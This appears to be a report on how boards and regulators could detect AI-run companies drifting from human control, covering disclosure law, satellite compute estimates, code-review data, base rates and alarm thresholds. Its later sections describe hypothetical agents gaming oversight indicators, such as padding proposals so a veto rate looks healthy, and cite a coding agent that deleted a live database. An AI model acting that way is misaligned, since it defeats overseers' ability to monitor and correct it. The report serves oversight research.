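The best traces are records made by someone outside the organization. In the United States, a lender that takes a company's equipment as security usually files a public notice to protect its claim. If the agents borrowed this way without a vote, a director could find the notice in the state's register even if the monthly report left out the loan. A journalist could find the same notice but wouldn't know that the loan needed a vote.

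The company's own filings are weaker evidence, partly because they arrive late. A private company in the UK has nine months after its financial year ends to file accounts, so a purchase at the start of the year can stay out of them for 21 months. The agents may also write the filings. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna chooses stock, sets prices and hires employees. Luna also posts the monthly updates on the shop's blog. Visiting the shop and counting customers would be a better way to check those updates.

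### What an AI-managed company in Delaware would have to reveal

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have registered, is considering a new legal form for businesses that AI manages, called the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) made the public case for it in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Nay heads the company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee supervising the test. She has said that an AI agent probably couldn't start an ordinary limited liability company today because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology.

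The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft bill that had not been introduced by 19 November. In October the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

Under the draft, an AIC has a single owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. The member sets up the company, so the agent can't create one by itself. Only organizations could take part in the test, but one human could own such an organization.

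The company's public certificate would list its name, its member, its registered office and registered agent, and a "reasonably detailed" statement of purpose, and would disclose that an AI agent runs the company. The bill forbids any other information in the certificate, so outsiders could not use it to learn about spending, staff, or how often the member overrules the AI agent.

The statement of purpose could still be very useful because it would give outsiders a dated baseline. Suppose the logistics company were an AIC with the stated purpose of delivering parcels for retailers. A creditor who discovered the night storage business could ask a court to dissolve the company for acting outside its purpose, and the member could become liable for knowingly allowing it. The member may amend the purpose at any time, but each amendment goes on the public record, so anyone could check whether the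 storage business started first. But the certificate probably wouldn't include the order to keep two fuel suppliers, and a purpose such as "logistics and related services" might cover almost anything.

Stan (2026) notes in *Delaware AIC* that an AIC could sign contracts, own property and be sued. Its name would have to identify it as an AIC, so a reporter could search court and property records for these companies. Today, such records don't show whether AI runs a company.

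The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action. The member could read these records and the state could request them, but Delaware's public-records law wouldn't cover what the regulator received. A fuel supplier would learn a little more than a journalist, because an AIC must tell trading partners who is behind it, when the test ends and where to complain.

A lawsuit might make the full log public. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, asks whether the log could then be used as evidence to defeat the owner's protection from liability. Owners who expect this may prefer agents that log very little, which would also make internal audits harder.

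### What large companies disclose about AI and human control

Most large companies tell the public little about these risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 companies: the world's 100 largest by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. It checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Language models made the initial classifications, and people reviewed every one.

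Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. Among the largest 1,000, the estimated share was 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). The risks closest to drift were among the rarest:

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Loss of human agency, including handing key decisions to AI | 4% |
| AI acting against human goals (misalignment) | 2% |
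| Problems arising between several AI agents | 1% |

Only 2 of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 acknowledged misalignment as a risk, while 11 acknowledged discrimination. Of the 100 companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure addressed. A reader who learns that a company has an "AI oversight committee" can't tell what the committee is supposed to prevent.

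Silence is nearly useless as a sign of drift, because 96 of the 100 largest companies say nothing about losing human agency. A company that raises the subject may have a problem, or may just be more candid in its disclosures. Saeri and colleagues stress that they measured what companies say in public, not what they do. They collected most of the documents in early 2026 and covered only listed companies, which left out OpenAI and Anthropic.

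The law requires little further public disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires companies to notify individuals in some cases and to prepare technical documents for regulators, but not to report publicly on the AI risks they face. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The EU has deferred its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

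California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. This framework is one of the few public baselines against which outsiders can compare an AI laboratory's later conduct. The Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but those reports aren't public.

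The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme, received reports from 24 organizations in its first round, but reviewers found them hard to compare or verify. The 2026 version asks about AI agents but still doesn't ask which risks an organization faces. None of these rules would require a delivery company to disclose that its agents had dropped a fuel supplier.

Mandatory reports might change behavior as well as inform outsiders. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of listed British companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to publish them. That result may not carry over to reports on human control, which, unlike emissions, has no agreed unit.

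### Estimating data centers from the air

A large data center is much harder to hide than a fuel contract. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates the computing capacity of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, the cooling equipment outside a building reveals roughly how much computing it can hold. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans, then use a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

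power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. If the analysts don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from the owner's recent purchases. They then divide the power by what each chip and its supporting equipment use.

At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates of each building's total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

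Power use is harder to estimate at other sites. When the analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated that the site used 1.5 gigawatts. They could tell the estimate was wrong because no building of that size could use so much power, but they might have missed a smaller error.

Epoch AI says its cooling estimates could in theory be off by a factor of two in either direction. Where it could compare them with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had already used those figures to adjust the model, so errors may be larger at new sites. It expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

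Suppose a laboratory reports 100 megawatts of computing at a site, and an outsider estimates 130. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true figure is between about 93 and 182, so the report could easily be right. An estimate of 200 would give a range of 143 to 280, and the laboratory would need to explain why its figure was lower. Changes at one site are probably easier to measure than its absolute size, because a mistake about the type of fan affects both the earlier and later estimates. But satellite images could not reveal the 20,000 computing hours missing from the earlier balance, because they were only 2% of the total.

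These estimates could corroborate a laboratory's figure for the computing it owns, but they wouldn't show how the laboratory uses it. A building full of chips looks the same from above whether they run safety research or a project nobody approved. AI companies also rent much of their computing, and who uses a given site is often secret. If agents at the logistics company rented a thousand extra chips from a cloud provider, the company's own buildings wouldn't change. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%).

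### Testing company claims against physical evidence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with satellite images of two data centers, Khazna's in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It reports inconsistencies and concludes that nobody should rely on official timelines and permits alone. A mismatch isn't necessarily a sign of dishonesty, because construction schedules slip and permits describe plans.

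Satellite images can also help identify a building. A large hall with rows of generators and cooling units is probably a data center, while one with only trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. The logistics company's night storage business would still be hard to spot, because ordinary imaging satellites need sunlight and the goods are indoors.

Investors pay for this kind of information. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis tracks 5,000 facilities using property records, permits, power use, information requests and satellite images. A rival could buy such data and notice an expansion long before it appeared in any accounts.

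Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have an even stronger reason to look. In January 2020 the short seller Muddy Waters circulated an anonymous report on the Chinese coffee chain Luckin. Investigators had recorded more than 11,000 hours of video in its shops and collected over 25,000 receipts. They estimated that Luckin had overstated the number of items each shop sold per day by at least 69% in one quarter and 88% in the next. In April, Luckin disclosed that employees appeared to have fabricated about $310 million in sales.

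This was a human fraud, but the method would work as well on an AI-run company with physical customers. Somebody could count the parcels leaving the logistics company's warehouses for a week and compare the total with its reported deliveries. The count would expose a false delivery figure, but not accurately reported deliveries made for the wrong customers. Relying on short sellers to investigate also leaves gaps, because they can't bet against a private company's shares, and an organization can drift while its profits rise.

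### Human review in public code

Organizations that publish their code often also leave a record of who checked it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a study of 224 organizations that develop AI in the open, covering 1,278 code repositories from prominent AI developers and 857 AI-related ones from larger organizations. The study compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were common, with three quarters ending in June 2026. In each quarter, the projects accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 proposed code changes, called pull requests.

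The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. Human reviewers made fewer comments for each thousand lines they reviewed:

| Type of change | Comments per thousand lines, relative to early 2024 |
|---|---|
| With detectable AI use | 36% |
| Without detectable AI use | 46% |

In the second group, the share of changes that a human formally reviewed stayed around 80%. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted every contributor equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

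Human review fell most for 42 "fleet" accounts, defined as those with at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, whether or not they used AI. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% later. In projects that were active throughout, the later share was about 40%.

Fewer comments per line could mean that reviewers pay less attention, but it could also result from larger changes. If a typical change grows from 100 lines to 250 and still gets four comments, the rate falls from 40 per thousand lines to 16. Software may also catch the small mistakes that people used to point out, and colleagues may discuss changes in private messages. The two groups are also hard to separate, because 17% of changes show traceable AI use, but the others surely contain some AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive" of reduced attention,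 and warn that commercial laboratories differ from open-source projects in several ways.

If an organization publishes its code, outsiders could use the same count to test a claim that people still check the agents' work. They could sample 100 accepted changes each quarter and record how many had a named human reviewer and whether the reviewers ever asked for revisions. If the organization reports that humans review everything but 40 of the 100 changes show no sign of human review, the reviews may have happened in private, but the organization should be able to produce records of them.

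## False alarms and how to combine indicators

An organization whose code changes show no human reviewer may have drifted, or its staff may review code in private. How worried an outsider should be depends partly on how rare drift is, which people easily forget after they see a warning sign.

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 AI-run companies, and 20 of them (2%) have drifted. An indicator flags 80% of the drifted companies but also 10% of the rest. It therefore flags 16 companies that have drifted and 98 that have not, so the probability that a flagged company has drifted is 16 ÷ 114, or about 14%.

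A second indicator of the same quality helps a lot if it is independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and likewise for correct alarms. It would flag about 13 of those 16 drifted companies and 10 of the 98 innocent ones, so the probability that a company flagged by both has drifted rises to 57%. But if the second indicator repeats the first, perhaps because both use the same payment log, it flags the same 114 companies and the probability stays at 14%.

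The chance that a company showing these signs has drifted depends heavily on the real base rate, which nobody knows. If only 0.5% of companies had drifted, the chance would be 4% with one sign and 24% with two independent signs. If drift were as common as securities fraud seems to be among large US companies, at about 10%, the figures would be 47% and 88%.

### Why the signs move together

Most of the proposed signs are partly correlated. Suppose the logistics company installs much better agents. That one improvement could move four indicators toward drift: the directors reject fewer proposals because the proposals are better, the company uses more computing, its staff can explain fewer decisions, and fewer people could do the work by hand.

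To see how much this matters, suppose that one innocent company in ten has recently automated this well. Each sign appears in 55% of these companies and in 5% of the other innocent ones, which still averages 10%. But two signs now appear together in 3.25% of innocent companies, compared with 1% if they were independent. If drifted companies still show each sign 80% of the time, independently, the results are:

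| Signs present | Probability of drift if signs are independent | Probability if successful automation links them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 57% | 29% |
| 3 | 91% | 38% |

An auditor should therefore ask whether the company has recently automated well. In this example, a single sign has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (80 ÷ 55) if the company has, but 16 (80 ÷ 5) if it hasn't.

She should also look for signs that better agents wouldn't produce, such as a bank balance that doesn't match the monthly report, a broken standing order, or a clear instruction that changed nothing. These have innocent causes too, but mostly different ones.

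### What measures of AI use leave out

Measures of how much an organization uses AI show this problem most clearly. In *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)*, Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) propose a score from 0 to 1,000 to track how deeply AI is embedded in work. The score combines how much and how often people use AI with the complexity of the tasks and the AI's autonomy. The logistics company would presumably score high whether its agents kept both fuel suppliers or dropped one.

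An online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, argues that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily lose any important power, and many would be pleased to have so much work done for them. Kulveit and colleagues left open how to tell the two apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

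The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the AI, their reports of feeling disempowered, and planted errors that approvers should catch. It also suggests checking whether people can predict what a system will do. A board could show its directors 20 pending decisions and ask what the agents will choose. If the directors predict 15 correctly in January and 8 in December, they understand their company less well than before, unless the December decisions were harder.

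Interviews can miss drift, because people may like what disempowers them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got above-average approval, though some users later regretted sending messages that the AI had written for them.

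A director might likewise sincerely say she is in control because the agents' briefings are pleasant to read. Planted errors would test her control better, although a commenter on the post points out that they mostly cover failures somebody has anticipated. They can also miss overseers who notice a problem but respond slowly, or who do nothing because they fear liability.

### Who gets flagged and who gets through

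Three kinds of innocent company are especially likely to raise alarms:

| Company | Signs it would show | Evidence that could clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast grower | Spending over budget, more computing, long contracts | Customers' own records showing that demand rose first |
| Innovator | New subsidiaries and lines of business, decisions without precedent | Board votes that came before each new activity |
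| Company whose AI is better than its staff | Few vetoes, decisions that staff can't explain, fading manual skills | Planted-flaw tests and independently measured results |

The third company is the hardest to clear. If its agents make better fuel decisions than anyone on the staff, a reviewer may fail to recognize a bad decision, and an auditor may struggle to plant a realistic one. The auditor would have to rely more on results, such as whether deliveries arrive and whether the company still has two suppliers.

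The drifted company most likely to escape detection is probably slow-growing, profitable and polite. For example, its agents might raise rural prices by 1% a month until most rural customers leave. Meanwhile, they stay within budget, report accurate figures, obey small orders, and propose nothing the directors would reject. If the drift began before anyone recorded a baseline, the agents' conduct would look normal even in a careful comparison with the past.

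A company that shows no sign on the 80% indicator has about a 0.5% chance of having drifted (4 ÷ 886). But that figure depends on the indicator working equally well on every kind of drift. If it detects only 10% of slow, profitable drift, the lack of a sign is almost no evidence that the company hasn't drifted in that way.

### Alarms in banks and hospitals

Banks have long dealt with frequent alarms about rare offenses. In 2017, 19 US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*. At banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. If that rate applied to all 19, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. A document from Swift, the bank-messaging network, puts false positives at roughly 70% to 95% of alerts, so the invented indicator's 86%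 false-positive rate above isn't unusually bad.

The Bank Policy Institute represents banks, which would like to do less of this work. A report can also be useful even if nobody follows up on it immediately. The ABA Banking Journal cites official figures showing that financial institutions had made related filings in over 87% of the cases US tax investigators recommended for prosecution in the past two years.

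Still, the work takes a lot of staff time. In a bank survey cited in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*, a suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours on average. At that rate, the 4.7 million reports filed in fiscal year 2024 would have taken about 100 million hours, or a year's work for some 50,000 people.

Penalties for failing to report can lead to more false alarms. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models banks that are fined for failing to report money laundering. In the model, if the fines are too high, banks also report transactions they hardly suspect, and investigators learn less from each report. But *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports because of inspections, and that the increase wasn't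 limited to low-quality ones. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to produce more reports, but not necessarily better ones.

Doctors who get frequent computer alerts about prescriptions dismiss many of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Depending on the study, doctors dismissed between 46.2% and 96.2% of them, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of those dismissals appropriate. As with a fall in vetoes, the dismissal rate alone can't distinguish good judgment from inattention. The five studies that looked at harm all found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate dismissals.

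People who see too many alarms may stop responding to them, which is called alarm fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes, overwork and repeated exposure to the same alert. If the cause is overwork, reviewers need fewer alarms or more colleagues. If it is repetition, combining the repeats into one alarm may help.

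*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, which doctors accepted more readily.

A more sensitive indicator can catch less drift if it raises more alarms than reviewers can properly investigate. If an indicator flags 80% of drifted companies and reviewers properly investigate 90% of its alarms, they catch 72% of those companies (0.8 × 0.9). If a lower threshold flags 95% but produces so many alarms that reviewers properly investigate only half, they catch about 48% (0.95 × 0.5).

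### Warning signs found after the event

Once somebody confirms that a company drifted, investigators will look back for signs that everyone missed, and they will probably find some whether or not the signs mean anything. If an auditor checks a company that hasn't drifted for 20 independent signs, each of which appears in 10% of such companies, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^20).

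*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows a subtler version of this problem. Ecologists look for signs that a lake or a fish population is approaching a tipping point, such as larger swings and successive measurements that grow more alike. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 still collapsed by chance.

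Many of these populations showed the supposed warning signs before they collapsed. A population falling toward extinction by chance makes a large, sustained move away from its usual size, which can look like a gradual loss of stability. Someone who studied only the collapsed populations could conclude that the signs predicted a tipping point that didn't exist. A method that tested for the specific process behind a tipping point raised no false alarms in the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings don't consider it immune to the problem.

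Fraud research has a similar problem. In Global Finance's *Forecasting Future Fraud*, the accounting researcher Joanne Horton notes that studies find companies beating earnings targets about three years before a fraud, but that the researchers already know a fraud took place. Many honest companies beat their targets too. A regulator of AI-run companies could avoid this problem by recording the same indicators at all of them before knowing which will drift, then comparing those that drifted with those that didn't.

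### When agents aim at the indicator

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. Bank supervision may be an example. Baer told the US Senate's banking committee in *Testimony of Greg Baer* that examiners grade large banks on things they can count, such as the number of alerts and reports, and don't consider whether the banks help catch serious criminals. A bank can improve such a grade by filing more reports.

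Agents could raise a veto rate as easily as they could lower a fraud score. Suppose the logistics company's board treats a veto rate below 4% as an alarm and rewards the agents for avoiding alarms. The agents submit 1,000 proposals and the directors reject 10, or 1%. If the agents add 40 obviously bad proposals and the directors reject those too, the rate rises to 50 in 1,040, or 4.8%. This avoids the alarm but leaves the directors less time for the proposals that matter.

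Other indicators are just as easy to satisfy. If the board requires a vote before one supplier gets 70% of the fuel orders, the agents may keep that supplier at 69%. If the board counts unexplained decisions, they can write a plausible explanation for each one.

Besides keeping some tests secret, the board can stop rewarding agents for the absence of alarms and rely on facts that are hard to fake. Agents that can easily produce 40 bad proposals would struggle to get hundreds of rural customers to confirm deliveries that never arrived. However, a company can't contest an alarm if secrecy keeps it from knowing what triggered it. A regulator could publish the general rules and keep only the dates and samples secret.

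### Three ways to combine signs

The simplest rule is to investigate whenever any one sign appears. It misses little but produces many false alarms. With independent indicators like the one above, the 1,000 companies would give these results:

| Rule | Drifted companies caught, of 20 | Innocent companies flagged, of 980 | Chance that a flagged company has drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 16 | 98 | 14% |
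| Either of two | 19 | 186 | 9% |
| Both of two | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Any of ten | 20 | 638 | 3% |

A weighted score combines the signs by adding points, for example one point for each doubling of a sign's likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 earns one point and a ratio of 8 earns three, while a reassuring result with a ratio of one-half subtracts a point. With a base rate of 2%, the odds of drift start at 1 to 49. Two independent three-point signs multiply those odds by 64, which makes them 64 to 49, or the same 57% as before. If successful automation could cause several signs together, their combined score should have a maximum, perhaps three points.

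Hospitals have compared these two approaches. Britain's National Early Warning Score gives points for abnormal pulse, breathing and other vital signs. Under its guidelines, staff call a doctor when the total reaches 5 or any single sign scores 3. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, used 942,887 sets of measurements to calculate what the single-sign rule would add at one hospital. Calls to doctors would rise from 220 to 307 a day. The number of deaths, cardiac arrests and unexpected intensive-care admissions preceded by a call would rise from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, which is almost 1,000 extra calls for each extra case.

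Too many false alarms can discredit the whole system. In *Abandoning the National Early Warning Score in our district general hospital*, Mylrea Lowndes, Mercer and Robinson (2014) report that unwarranted alarms led to a "potentially dangerous lack of faith" among staff. The score's weights also have to suit the patients. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025) tested a version designed for frail older people. At the same cut-off, 50% of its alarms were correct, compared with 37% for the standard score. A score for AI-run companies would similarly need weights that don't penalize ordinary automation.

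But a total can hide one very serious sign behind several good results. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that extreme values should still bring a doctor, and that milder ones could just mean more frequent checks. A board could likewise use a total for ordinary signs but investigate at once if the agents borrow without a vote, block an auditor or edit the mandate.

Intelligence services use a third method, indications and warning, which US agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts decide what signs they would expect before an attack, then watch for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this method to AI systems. It uses "indicator" for a behavior to watch for and "indication" for documented evidence that the behavior has occurred. Its seven indicators include deception,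 self-preservation and unauthorized resource acquisition.

The warning level rises from 0 to 5 as evidence accumulates:

| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree |
| 3 | Repeated incidents in real use, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment or measurable harm |
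| 5 | Control has failed, and corrections don't work |

The method's main advantage is that analysts commit to the signs before they know the outcome, which helps them avoid the trap that Boettiger and Hastings describe. It also combines laboratory evidence with real incidents, and a board can understand the levels without statistics.

The framework's weakness is how it counts indicators. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list three for the coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025: deception, self-preservation and scheming. Counted literally, the incident would meet a condition for level 4, although all three labels describe the same few actions and the false statements may have been guesses. An analyst should check whether indicators rest on separate evidence before adding them up. The framework also covers AI systems rather than whole organizations, and it doesn't specify a response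 for each level.

### How the costs of error set the threshold

A response to an alarm is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let *p* be the probability of drift, *B* the net benefit of responding to a drifted company, and *C* the cost of responding to an innocent one. The board should act if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose, for simplicity, that any of these responses would save the logistics company $500,000 if it had drifted:

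| Response | Cost if the company is innocent | Probability of drift that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for records and check one outside source | $1,000 | 0.2% |
| Order an independent audit | $50,000 | 9% |
| Require human approval of all large contracts | $150,000 | 23% |
| Suspend the agents | $1,500,000 | 75% |

At the 2% base rate of drift, a request for records, the cheapest check, is worth making even without an alarm, so it should be routine. It fixes less than a suspension does, but even a benefit of $50,000 would justify it. One sign raises the probability of drift to 14%, which justifies an audit, and two independent signs raise it to 57%, which justifies human approval of contracts. Three independent signs raise it to 91%, which would justify suspension. If the three signs are linked by successful automation, the probability is only 38%, which is too low to justify suspension.

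The results of less disruptive responses, such as audits, also help the board decide what to do next. Suppose an audit finds a serious problem in 80% of companies that have drifted and 5% of those that haven't. If the company showed one sign beforehand, a bad audit raises the probability of drift from 14% to 72%, just short of the threshold for suspension. A clean audit lowers it to about 3%, and the board can return to routine checks.

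The threshold also depends on who is acting, so the same fraud models can be too costly for auditors but worthwhile for regulators. In an example from the Kelley School of Business, newer fraud models catch 42 of 60 frauds among 10,000 companies but also flag 3,976 honest companies, or about 95 false alarms for each fraud caught. *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2021) found that even the best models exceed 100. Beneish adds that audit firms' lawyers resisted such models because they feared lawsuits over false alarms.

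The threshold falls if drift could do much more damage. If suspending the agents in time would save an AI laboratory $50 million, the same $1.5 million suspension would be justified at a probability of about 3%. However, suspending a laboratory's agents would probably cost far more, and the calculation becomes unreliable when nobody can estimate the damage.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at the highest levels there may be too little time between detecting a problem and containing it. A board can decide in advance which events will trigger an automatic one-day pause. If the logistics company's staff can keep urgent deliveries moving by hand, a mistaken pause might cost $40,000, and pausing would be justified at a 7% chance of drift. The directors could use the day to call the bank, the fuel suppliers and a few rural customers before deciding whether to switch the agents back on.
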